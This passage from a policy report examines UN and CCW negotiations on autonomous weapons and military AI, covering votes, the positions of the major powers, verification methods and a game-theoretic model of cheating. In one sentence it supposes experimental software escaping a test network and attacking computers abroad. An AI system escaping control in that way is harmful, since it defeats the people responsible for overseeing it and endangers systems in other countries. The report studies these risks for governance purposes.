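| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2 a.m. the majority had given up the word "protocol" and any promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" left the mandate with no reference to the two tiers. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to the *Guardian*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

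According to rumors among delegates, Russia's chief negotiator had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, most of the night's concessions could not have won Russia's agreement, because they changed only what the parties would negotiate. Russia had hinted at this position in September, when it told the preparatory meeting that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions" and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

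The American role is less clear. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text, in September and again in November, and Jurist attributes the failure to both. But in accounts of the final hours, only Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The United States got an outcome it preferred without being the last to object, so nobody outside its government can say whether it would have blocked a mandate that Russia accepted.

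The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Progress or delay

Switzerland called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, but admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the group that publishes Løvold's reports, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

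One way to judge between these views is to compare the new task with three of the earlier tasks the parties have set since 2013.

| Decided in | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To "discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | To "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | To "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

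The word "elaborate" was not new in 2026. The parties had already told the group to "elaborate" measures in 2021 (United Nations, 2022), and two years of work under that mandate brought a treaty no closer. Supporters of the Swiss view can fairly point out that the group's task did change, from measures to elements and then to a whole instrument with a date attached.

The loss of "negotiate" from the mandate may also matter less than it seemed at first. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. But the CCW's new mandate, unlike that one, does not name a convention, so the parties will have to agree on the contents of their instrument and then, separately, on its legal force. Russia and the United States can each block agreement at both stages. On balance, the new mandate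 is mostly a delay, though it includes some useful work. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues, and the new one does not oblige the parties to do more than deliberate.

The group's first draft will give an early sign of which reading is right, depending on whether it prohibits anything that existing law does not. If Russia objects to even discussing such a prohibition, the legal status of the final text will hardly matter.

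### What consensus gives and takes away

The consensus rule gives Panama the same veto as Russia, but a veto is useful only to a state that prefers the existing situation. Panama wanted new law. It could have rejected Saturday morning's text as too weak, but the expert group's mandate was expiring, and a refusal might have ended CCW talks on autonomous weapons altogether. Russia could leave without an agreement and lose nothing. This is why the majority made nearly all the concessions, despite its numbers.

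Supporters of the consensus rule usually argue, with some justification, that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject, the United Kingdom called it "uniquely suited" to the work, and China expected the next mandate to come from consensus-based talks. All three accepted the September definition, and a definition accepted by governments that build these weapons is more useful than one written without them. However, taking part has not made these powers more willing to accept limits. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, attributes their reluctance to rivalry and a wish to keep their military advantage, and further discussion seems unlikely to remove either.

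Consensus has produced binding law in the past. In 2003 the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol V, which requires the states that join it to clear unexploded shells, bombs and other remnants of war from territory they control after the fighting, and to help clear the ones they left elsewhere. China, Russia and the United States all joined. The *Guardian*, again as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, which is too sweeping.

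The newspaper's claim does hold in a narrower form, because the parties have not restricted how states may use a type of weapon since May 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines and booby traps. They had banned blinding lasers the year before. Protocol V requires armed forces to clean up explosives left behind after a war, but it does not forbid the use of any weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict weapons that armed forces want to use, and consensus is much harder to reach when a major power expects a treaty to weaken it in battle.

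### Why the majority in New York has not opened treaty talks

Russia cannot veto a resolution in the General Assembly. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, and the next led to informal consultations in New York. In the First Committee, 156 states voted for the 2025 resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the figure a year later at 163.

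The Assembly could vote to open treaty negotiations but has not yet done so. One reason is that more states support these resolutions than support a treaty. A government gives up little by voting for a report or a consultation, and it need not say what it thinks of a ban. In November 2026, even the campaigners counted only 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. If the Assembly treated the matter as an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority, 98 votes would be enough only if 49 or fewer states voted no.

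Many governments have also preferred to let the CCW finish its talks. Its expert group had a mandate until the end of 2026, and the First Committee votes in October and early November, so this year's vote came before anyone knew the outcome of the Review Conference. Russia argues that moving the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. Governments that want a treaty may share some of that worry, since a majority can start negotiations but cannot make Russia or the United States join. A treaty without them would not cover some of the most capable autonomous weapons.

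That objection is now weaker. It rested on the possibility that the CCW might deliver a treaty the major powers would accept, which the events of November make less likely. Løvold concludes that states serious about new law will have to pursue it elsewhere. But the new mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait again, because the expert group will still have more than a year to work when the First Committee next votes in autumn 2027.

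## Can the UN General Assembly bring all states into one process?

The General Assembly has come closer than any other forum to bringing all states into one discussion of military AI. All 193 UN members belong to it, and no single state can block its resolutions. By contrast, at least 65 UN members are not parties to the CCW, and Russia was not invited to the REAIM summits. The Assembly's yearly resolutions on military AI have passed by very large majorities, but the United States stayed away from the first meeting they set up. The Assembly has also left autonomous weapons mainly to the CCW, so even full attendance would not bring the whole subject into one process.

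### From the summits to a resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought military AI to the First Committee within two months of the Seoul summit. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces their draft to the summits, and the wording supports this. Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), repeats the Seoul text's phrase about human judgement and control over the use of force almost unchanged, but only in the preamble. A preamble records what states had in mind, while the numbered paragraphs contain what they decided, so the idea has somewhat less weight in the resolution than in the Seoul text. The resolution omits the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons.

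In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI, from the first plans for a system to its decommissioning. It encouraged states to hold discussions and called on them to voluntarily share good practices with developing countries. Its main firm instruction was for the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and report back.

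That restriction avoided a clash with the CCW's expert group and may have won votes from governments that did not want the Assembly to take over the group's work. But it also divided the subject, so the expert group covers a drone that selects its own target, while the Assembly's new process covers software that recommends the same target to an officer.

The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. It includes a separate resolution on nuclear weapons.

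| Text | Date | Vote | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239, military AI | December 2024 | 159–2–5 | A report by the secretary-general |
| Resolution 80/58, military AI | December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118–9–44 | A demand for human control over nuclear command systems |
| 2026 text, military AI | 30 October 2026 (First Committee) | 171 in favour | A "structured dialogue" |

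Support for the first military AI text changed little between the First Committee and the full Assembly. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

The growing totals overstate the growth in support. In the full Assembly, 8 more states voted in favour in 2025 than in 2024, but 11 more took part, so the share in favour slipped from about 96 to 94 per cent. The change in the United States' vote mattered more than the eight extra votes. It supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

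### What governments told the secretary-general

The secretary-general's report, A/80/78, came out in June 2025 and was the first by a secretary-general on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. It summarises governments' views, lists proposals for rules and reproduces the submissions in an annex. It also covers how AI may combine with cyber operations, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. The governments that replied broadly agreed that existing law applies to military AI, but did not agree on how much human control it requires.

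Only 31 states sent views. Even if all of them had voted for resolution 79/239, four out of five of the states that supported it did not send any. Some may have lacked the staff to reply, but the low response also shows that voting for a report commits a government to little.

The Assembly also invited companies, researchers and campaigners to contribute. Their submissions appear untranslated in the annex. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares warned that geopolitical competition makes armed forces more likely to use AI in complex settings for which it is not suited.

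### Why the exchanges were informal

The next resolution, 80/58, had 63 co-sponsors when the Netherlands and South Korea introduced it in November 2025, according to the United Nations. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The drafters wanted governments to meet in 2026, but several delegations asked what kind of meetings they would be approving. A proposal for webinars, possibly meant to save money and let more people join, got little support. The drafters settled on "exchanges", a term broad enough for most delegations to accept.

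Some delegations wanted an assurance that the exchanges would not prejudice their later positions, and one wanted the exchanges to have no official status. Others argued that existing bodies could do the work, in particular the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and can agree on recommendations. In the days before the vote, supporters told the major powers that three days of talks was a modest request. The concessions may have reassured other governments, but Russia and the United States still voted no.

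They also limited what the meeting could achieve. The Assembly asked only for a factual summary, which UNODA was to write for the First Committee. Ong notes that informal UN consultations are usually not broadcast, whereas formal debates have recordings and transcripts online. Delegates can therefore speak more freely, but outsiders cannot easily compare what a government said with what it does later.

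### Three days in Geneva

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and other participants met from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first talks on military AI under UN auspices. According to UNODA, Resolution 80/58 had opened the talks to the "full participation" of states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, researchers, companies and campaigners.

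UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided the three days into 13 sessions. Delegations had three minutes each for general remarks. Later sessions covered terminology, current trends, each stage of the life cycle, other technologies, capacity-building and proposals for rules. On the last afternoon, participants discussed what to do next.

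The agenda names 18 speakers for the substantive sessions, most of them from universities and research institutes. Three came from companies: Microsoft, the Turkish defence firm HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge. Only one, Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya, worked for a defence ministry. Ong had argued just before the meeting that governments needed to involve their defence officials, because diplomats and lawyers cannot credibly say how armed forces will use AI. Defence officials could still speak from the floor, but the organisers evidently relied on outside experts to lead the discussion.

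Experts from developing countries were most prominent in the session on capacity-building, where the three speakers came from Kenya, Argentina and Ecuador. One of them, Arguello, warns in *Executive Summary*, a policy brief based on her remarks, that importing a foreign AI system can create dependency. The brief lists five questions for a government to ask before it signs a military AI contract. That advice would be useful to the many states at the REAIM consultations that expected to buy their systems abroad.

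Companies, researchers and campaigners also had a session to present their own work. But the agenda included the question of how later talks could include them "while preserving State-led decision making". Governments gave up little by letting them take full part in June, because the meeting made no decisions. These groups may find it harder to keep that access once there is a text to negotiate.

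Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to simple exchanges of information. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful, but they agreed on few other steps.

A ban on AI in targeting would go well beyond the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, because it would cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which Klare says US forces used to help identify targets in Iran. Armed forces that already rely on such software are unlikely to accept a ban. An exchange of information is much easier to accept, though governments could take part without changing anything they do. States that want such different things can agree to keep talking but will struggle to agree on a mandate.

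### The structured dialogue and its alternatives

At the end of the exchanges, South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the next few months to consider follow-up steps for the Assembly. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to all, and that many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, as the obvious choice. Several states wanted such a group to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Russia proposed using the Disarmament Commission instead.

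| Format | Who can take part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 exchanges | All states, organisations, companies, researchers and campaigners | It took no decisions | A factual summary |
| Open-ended working group | All UN members, and others if its mandate allows | By the rule that its mandate sets | Recommendations on chosen topics |
| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | Recommendations, including guiding principles |

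The sponsors' 2026 text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, published by South Korea's government. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, so at most 22 UN members opposed it, abstained or did not vote.

"Structured dialogue" has no fixed meaning at the UN. The term suggests something more regular than the June exchanges but less ambitious than a working group that drafts recommendations. If the dialogue can only produce another factual summary, it will add little to the June exchanges. If it can adopt recommendations, states will have to decide whether one government can block them and whether companies and campaigners may comment on drafts. A longer dialogue would allow more detailed work but would be harder for small delegations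 to follow.

Timing may explain the cautious name. The First Committee voted before the CCW's Review Conference, and Just Security had noted in July that many states wanted to know the future of the CCW's expert group before committing to a new process. A dialogue let the sponsors keep up momentum without creating a rival negotiating body.

The Review Conference then gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. The extension makes it less likely that states will soon combine the two subjects. A dialogue held in 2027 or 2028 would run alongside the group's work. Governments have also had to staff recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

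UNIDIR added another forum in October 2026. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR planned to bring together people from every relevant sector to work on military AI, although its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The forum could give the dialogue technical advice or compete with it for the same few experts.

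Ong suggests that defence ministries might make more progress outside the UN, at major defence conferences. UN bodies treat military AI as a disarmament problem and have traditionally sought to restrict weapons. This approach does not appeal to defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly, and they might cooperate more readily on practical matters such as testing. Such cooperation could start sooner than a UN process, but Ong has like-minded ministries in mind, so it would leave out many of the states that the Assembly includes.

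### What the three largest military powers want

The United States objects to the UN's role. During the negotiations on resolution 80/58, the US delegation repeated that it did not want to over-regulate AI or take part in global AI governance at the UN. When states adopted the resolution, the United States argued that determining the future of AI at the UN was a gross violation of national sovereignty. It then stayed away from the June exchanges. Earlier in 2026, it had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the Disarmament Commission for similar reasons. The commission could meet only informally that year, to discuss its working methods.

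That episode weakens the suggestion in Just Security that a consensus rule might attract the United States. The Disarmament Commission already works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any recommendation it disliked, but it still refused to let the commission take up the subject. Under the current administration, a consensus rule would probably bring in only Russia, and the other participants would lose their ability to outvote Russia.

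Russia voted against the resolutions in 2024 and 2025, but it attended the exchanges and submitted a working paper. The Disarmament Commission appealed to Russia because it met the country's demand for consensus, had universal membership, did specialised work and had experience in developing recommendations. Russia thought the commission could agree on practical guiding principles for military AI.

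The proposal has some merit because the commission is open to every UN member, which answers Russia's complaint that REAIM serves a narrow group. The commission had also already been discussing emerging technologies, as the Assembly noted in resolution 79/239. But Russia made the proposal a few months after the United States had stopped the commission from meeting formally. *Just Security* calls the suggestion "perhaps mischievous", and Russia must have known that Washington would probably oppose it. Russia may have wanted to look cooperative without risking an agreement.

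Russia supports a UN role in civilian AI. In November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia had sponsored the draft, according to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), a report from a Russian state broadcaster. A Russian diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI should not be the monopoly of selected states or companies. But Russia wants a veto in military AI, where new rules, unlike those for civilian AI, might restrict its armed forces.

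China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China's stated position is the closest of the three to that of most states, but *Just Security* expects it to be cautious about anything that would soon constrain its military advantages. Supporting a process places few constraints on China while the mandate is vague, and the American absence makes China look more cooperative than the United States.

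### Can a process without the United States be universal?

*Just Security* argues that a process is universal if every state can join, even if some don't. By this standard, the June exchanges were universal and the REAIM summits were not. This is a reasonable test of fairness, because if every state had to take part, any government could discredit a process by staying away.

Whether a process would work without the United States depends on the task. Suppose states agreed to notify one another when an AI system malfunctioned near a border. Without the United States, the agreement would not cover a country that uses Maven in its commands around the world, and a rival could not use that channel to ask whether an American drone had strayed by accident.

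Guidance for buyers would suffer less without US participation, because it depends more on suppliers than on American diplomats. Microsoft was on the list of speakers in June even though the US government did not attend. Other states could also agree on how existing law applies to decision-support systems. The United States could ignore their interpretation, but allies that had accepted it and had to operate alongside American forces might still raise questions.

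The United States still has some ties to UN work on the subject. According to ABC News, Geiss said that UNIDIR's new centre on AI, peace and security had received funding from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state can fund research and still oppose UN rules, so the money does not show that Washington will join the dialogue. But American experts and officials could meet those of other states through the centre. American policy could also change again, as it did between the votes of 2024 and 2025. Other states therefore need not wait for the United States before starting a new process, but until it joins, they should expect more progress on procurement and training than on preventing accidents between major powers.

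### A large majority without the nuclear powers

Resolution 80/23 shows that a majority can achieve little when the states concerned do not join it. Mexico proposed the text with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The United Nations lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not vote for the text either, so all 118 votes in favour came from states without nuclear weapons of their own.

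The nuclear-armed states do not necessarily want machines to decide on a launch, and five of them have already made some commitment to human control. But the resolution goes further by covering the command, control and communications systems that carry the warnings and orders on which a launch decision depends. A government could also object to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons while accepting the rest.

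Resolution 80/58 received 49 more votes than the nuclear text in the same Assembly session, and China supported it. But it only asked governments to attend a three-day meeting, and the United States still declined. If the structured dialogue leads to a demand as specific as the one on nuclear command, the resolution's sponsors can expect to lose some of their 171 votes, probably including those of states with the most advanced military AI.

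## What keeps advanced and developing states from agreeing?

Governments divide over military AI more by military power than by wealth. The states with the most to lose from limits tend to resist them, and no one can reliably check whether a rival is following a rule. Secrecy, distrust and the number of forums also make agreement harder, but the evidence that they prevent it is weaker.

### Rich against poor, or strong against weak?

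Many governments do not fit the common picture of a rich North that builds military AI and a poor South that wants to restrain it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are rich and seek a treaty on autonomous weapons. India has resisted one, and in 2023 it joined Russia in voting against the First Committee's first draft resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations. China supports UN talks while it builds up its own capability. In September 2025, 42 countries called the CCW draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than half of them were high-income states by the World Bank's classification. Bruun and colleagues list Germany, Norway and Switzerland among them, alongside Mozambique, Pakistan and Sierra Leone.

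Two General Assembly votes in December 2025 allow a rough test. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every state that voted against either resolution or abstained. The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Ten states voted against the resolution on military AI or abstained. The table sorts these states first by World Bank income group and then by military spending. By SIPRI's figures, the ten largest spenders in 2024 were the United States, China, Russia, Germany, India, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, France and Japan.

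| Group | Opposed or abstained on autonomous weapons | Opposed or abstained on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-income states (about 64) | 5 (8%) | 4 (6%) |
| All other states (about 129) | 8 (6%) | 6 (5%) |
| Ten largest military spenders | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) |
| All other states (183) | 9 (5%) | 7 (4%) |

A state's income made almost no difference to whether it withheld support, but the largest military spenders were about eight times as likely to do so as other states. Military capability therefore predicts votes better than income does, although the top ten spenders are a small sample and spending is a crude measure of skill with AI. Israel, for example, develops advanced systems but is not in the top ten. Neither measure explains the votes of Burundi or Nicaragua, which are not rich or heavily armed.

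Capability matters most when a text concerns something a state already has. France and the United Kingdom voted against the demand for human control over nuclear command systems, though they did not vote against these two resolutions or abstain on them. Similarly, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributed the weak outcome of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

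Military capability cannot explain why governments change their positions. The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, though its armed forces had changed little. According to the Arms Control Association, the US delegation said the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. By then President Trump was calling for the United States to win a "race" for dominance in AI. India moved the other way and was not among the 13 states that voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained.

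The North–South divide fits arguments about access to technology better than arguments about limits on military AI. Western governments opposed China's resolution on peaceful uses, and the United States and the European Union objected to Russia's draft on the UN's role in civilian AI. But the United States and most EU governments disagree with each other about military limits.

The technical disputes also put richer and poorer states on the same side. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count as autonomous only if it could identify, select and engage a target, because they feared a looser definition would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to remove it so that the talks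 would also cover weapons that injure people or destroy objects. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these disagreements are really about which weapons a future instrument should leave out.

### Why cheating might pay

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two advanced states promise restraint, such as having a person approve every strike. Each state values the possible outcomes as follows, using illustrative numbers.

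| Outcome | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| Both states show restraint | 6 |
| Neither does | 3 |
| The state cheats and its rival does not find out | 10 |
| The state cheats and its rival finds out | 3 |

A state that cheats and is found out gets only 3 because its rival then gives up restraint too. If p is the chance of detection, the average value of cheating is:

10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p

Restraint is worth 6, so it is the better choice only if 6 is greater than 10 − 7p, where p is the chance of detection. That chance must therefore exceed 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

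Now suppose that many other states have endorsed the rule, most of which lack the technology. They impose a reputational penalty of 2 on any state caught cheating, perhaps through lost votes, contracts or access to bases. Detected cheating is now worth 1 instead of 3, and the average value of cheating falls to 10 − 9p. The threshold drops to 4/9, or about 44 per cent. States that could never build such a weapon can therefore make restraint worthwhile in some cases where it otherwise would not be.

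But their influence has limits. With a reputational penalty of c, the threshold is 4/(7 + c). Lowering it to 25 per cent would require a penalty of 9, which is more than restraint is worth, and 10 per cent would require a penalty of 33. Disapproval works well when detection is already fairly likely but has almost no effect when detection is rare. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI with only four other states, which suggests that it does not consider isolation at the UN very damaging.

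Developing states may therefore achieve more by raising the chance of detection. Those with fighting on their territory can collect wreckage, interview witnesses and publish the results. A buyer can require access to the supplier's records in its contract.

The model leaves out mistaken accusations. If an honest state faces a 20 per cent risk that one will end the arrangement, restraint is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, and the threshold without the reputational cost rises from 57 to about 66 per cent. Such mistakes are likely with software because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack.

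It also ignores what happens to a state that keeps its promise while its rival cheats. If that state might lose a war, it may refuse to promise anything, even if the cheating would probably be detected. A third power might gain if the other two hold back. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Türkiye and Austria accepted the same words on human control in September 2026 but read them differently. But an armed force gives up very little by accepting some limits, since no commander wants a weapon that might attack friendly troops.

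### Why compliance is hard to check

In arms control, verification means checking whether states keep their commitments. It is easiest with things that inspectors can count or sample, such as missiles or chemicals. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile, but watching it delete a program proves little because the state may have another copy. An army can also change its software the day after an inspection, so a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval might now attack without it, even though it looks the same.

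Inspecting the hardware also reveals little about whether its use is civilian or military. A crop-spraying drone and an armed one can use the same cameras, processors and radio links, and one data centre can serve both a hospital and a military targeting staff.

An observer also cannot see autonomy from outside. Two identical drones may each destroy a truck, one after an operator presses a button and the other without any human action. A test can prove that a weapon is able to attack on its own, but not that it is unable to, because the owner may have switched the function off for the test. This is a particular problem for the definition that states agreed in September 2026, which the chair interprets as depending on what a system can do. An inspector would therefore probably need to see the code and have engineers explain it.

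Decision-support systems are even harder to check. A person approves each target, so an inspector would have to find out whether that person had enough time and information to refuse. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is spreading through early warning and reconnaissance, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to ABC News.

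### Logs, inspections and chip counts

One proposed remedy is better record-keeping, and the A Coruña text of February 2026 encourages audit trails. A log could show when an operator saw a target, what the screen displayed and how long the operator took to approve the strike. To guard against later tampering, a state could give other governments a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer match. However, a hash cannot show that the original log was complete or truthful. Armed forces will also be reluctant to hand over files that reveal their targets and tactics, so logs are likely to be most useful to a state's own investigators.

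Inspectors could instead examine how a state tests its weapons, which would reveal much less than handing over the code. They would ask who carries out the legal review, what conditions the tests cover and whether a software update leads to new tests. Suppliers could provide some of the evidence, although UNIDIR's guidelines for them are voluntary. The main weakness is that a sound procedure does not prove that soldiers are using the version that passed.

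The draft on autonomous weapons lost wording that would have helped such inspectors. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an agency account of reporting by the *Washington Post*, says that American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. An inspector could check reliability against test results much more easily than they could check the "control" that remains in the text.

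Some researchers propose monitoring computing power. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, or devices in the data centre could record how operators use the chips. This might reveal the training of a large new model for intelligence analysis, but it would reveal little about most weapons. A program that recognises tanks can run on a cheap processor inside a drone. An army can also adapt an existing model with far less computing power than the original training required, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI at all.

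Combining methods would work better than relying on any single one. If logs, inspections and chip counts each had an independent 25 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, at least one would succeed about 58 per cent of the time, just above the 57 per cent threshold in the example. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a state that falsifies its logs will probably falsify its test records too.

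### Secrecy and distrust between the great powers

Verification requires armed forces to reveal things they have good military reasons to hide. An enemy that learns how a weapon recognises tanks can disguise its own or build decoys. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson considers the development of military AI far more opaque than nuclear capabilities. If planners cannot see what a rival has, they may assume the worst and build more themselves.

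Governments also negotiate in secret. During the final bargaining in September 2026, the UN's cameras were off and campaigners were out of the room. Prokerala reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. Privacy can help governments make concessions that would be unpopular at home, but here it let the two governments remove safeguards without defending the deletions in public, which limited the damage to their reputations.

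Distrust and a desire for military advantage are hard to tell apart because both lead a government to refuse limits. A government worried mainly about cheating should want rules that are easy to check, but the United States and Russia removed wording that inspectors could have tested, which is one clue that they wanted an advantage. Pearson also points to advantage, finding that neither the United States nor China is willing to give up a technological lead for the sake of caution.

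The record points more directly to these governments' desire for advantage than to distrust, though distrust probably reinforces that desire. They may distrust one another and think inspections could never work, which is plausible given the weaknesses of the available methods. But that does not explain why the United States voted against a resolution that set no limits to verify and mainly resulted in a three-day exchange of views.

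### The cost of overlapping forums

A ministry that already struggles to send experts abroad cannot prepare properly for all the meetings that deal with military AI, and Just Security notes that even large states find it difficult. In 2026 the Geneva meetings included ten days of the CCW's expert group, three days of informal exchanges, two days of UNIDIR's conference and a Review Conference scheduled for five days. There were also the REAIM summit and the First Committee. At its 2025 session, the First Committee adopted 63 drafts on every kind of disarmament, and delegations asked for 160 votes on whole texts or parts of them, according to the United Nations.

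Separate forums also give governments reasons to wait. In 2026, many wanted to wait until the CCW had decided its own future. A government that wants no rules can exploit this by arguing in each forum that the subject belongs in another.

Yet some of the overlap is useful. Bruun and colleagues report that 96 states attended the General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Many participants welcomed the chance to discuss police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, because the CCW focuses on the law of war. Some small states also have diplomats in New York but none in Geneva.

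Overlap between forums is unlikely to be a major cause of the deadlock. From 2014 to 2022, the CCW was almost the only intergovernmental forum working regularly on autonomous weapons, and states agreed on eleven guiding principles in that period but no treaty. Merging the forums would save small delegations time and money, but it would not change what the major military powers are willing to accept.

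### Which obstacles can dialogue reduce?

The table ranks the obstacles by the strength of the evidence that they have prevented agreement.

| Obstacle | Main evidence | What dialogue can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of a military advantage | Votes by the largest military spenders; the deletions of September 2026 | Little, though it can identify limits that cost armed forces nothing |
| American opposition to a UN role | The change of vote in 2025 and the stated reason for it | Little under the current policy, but experts can stay in contact |
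| Disagreement about terms and existing law | Open disputes over "lethal", "identify" and human control | A good deal, as the agreed definition shows |
| Weak verification | Strong technical reasons, but no direct test in negotiations | Some, through shared test methods and log formats |
| Secrecy and distrust | Public accusations, which also fit a desire for advantage | Some, through warnings and exchanges of information |
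| Overlapping forums | Complaints about workload, but deadlock even with one forum | A good deal, if organisers coordinate their calendars |

Verification ranks below disagreement about terms because the CCW's parties have not yet had to design an inspection system. In November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate. If they do begin negotiating, verification could quickly become a much larger obstacle. The CCW also decides by consensus, so one major power can block a decision by refusing. The table omits this rule because it is not a separate reason to refuse.

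Rivals can reduce distrust without settling their larger disputes. Geiss pointed to a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security, according to ABC News. One government might use it to warn the other that experimental software had escaped from a test network and begun attacking computers abroad. Neither side would have to reveal its code or limit its weapons, so a government that rejects a treaty could still take part. But each would have to believe the other's warnings, and a state planning a cyberattack could send a false one as cover.

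## What do past weapons treaties show?

Rival states have agreed to limit weapons before, despite secrecy and distrust, and campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons rely heavily on that record. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that earlier disarmament treaties prove a ban is achievable and likely to work. Its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* was more careful. It accepted that no single treaty is a complete model, but held that negotiators could save time by borrowing parts from several.

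The six treaties discussed here differ widely, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each. Did the main states that had the weapon join? Did the text define the weapon clearly? Could anyone check compliance? What did states without the weapon receive? What did companies, scientists and campaigners do?

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two classes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

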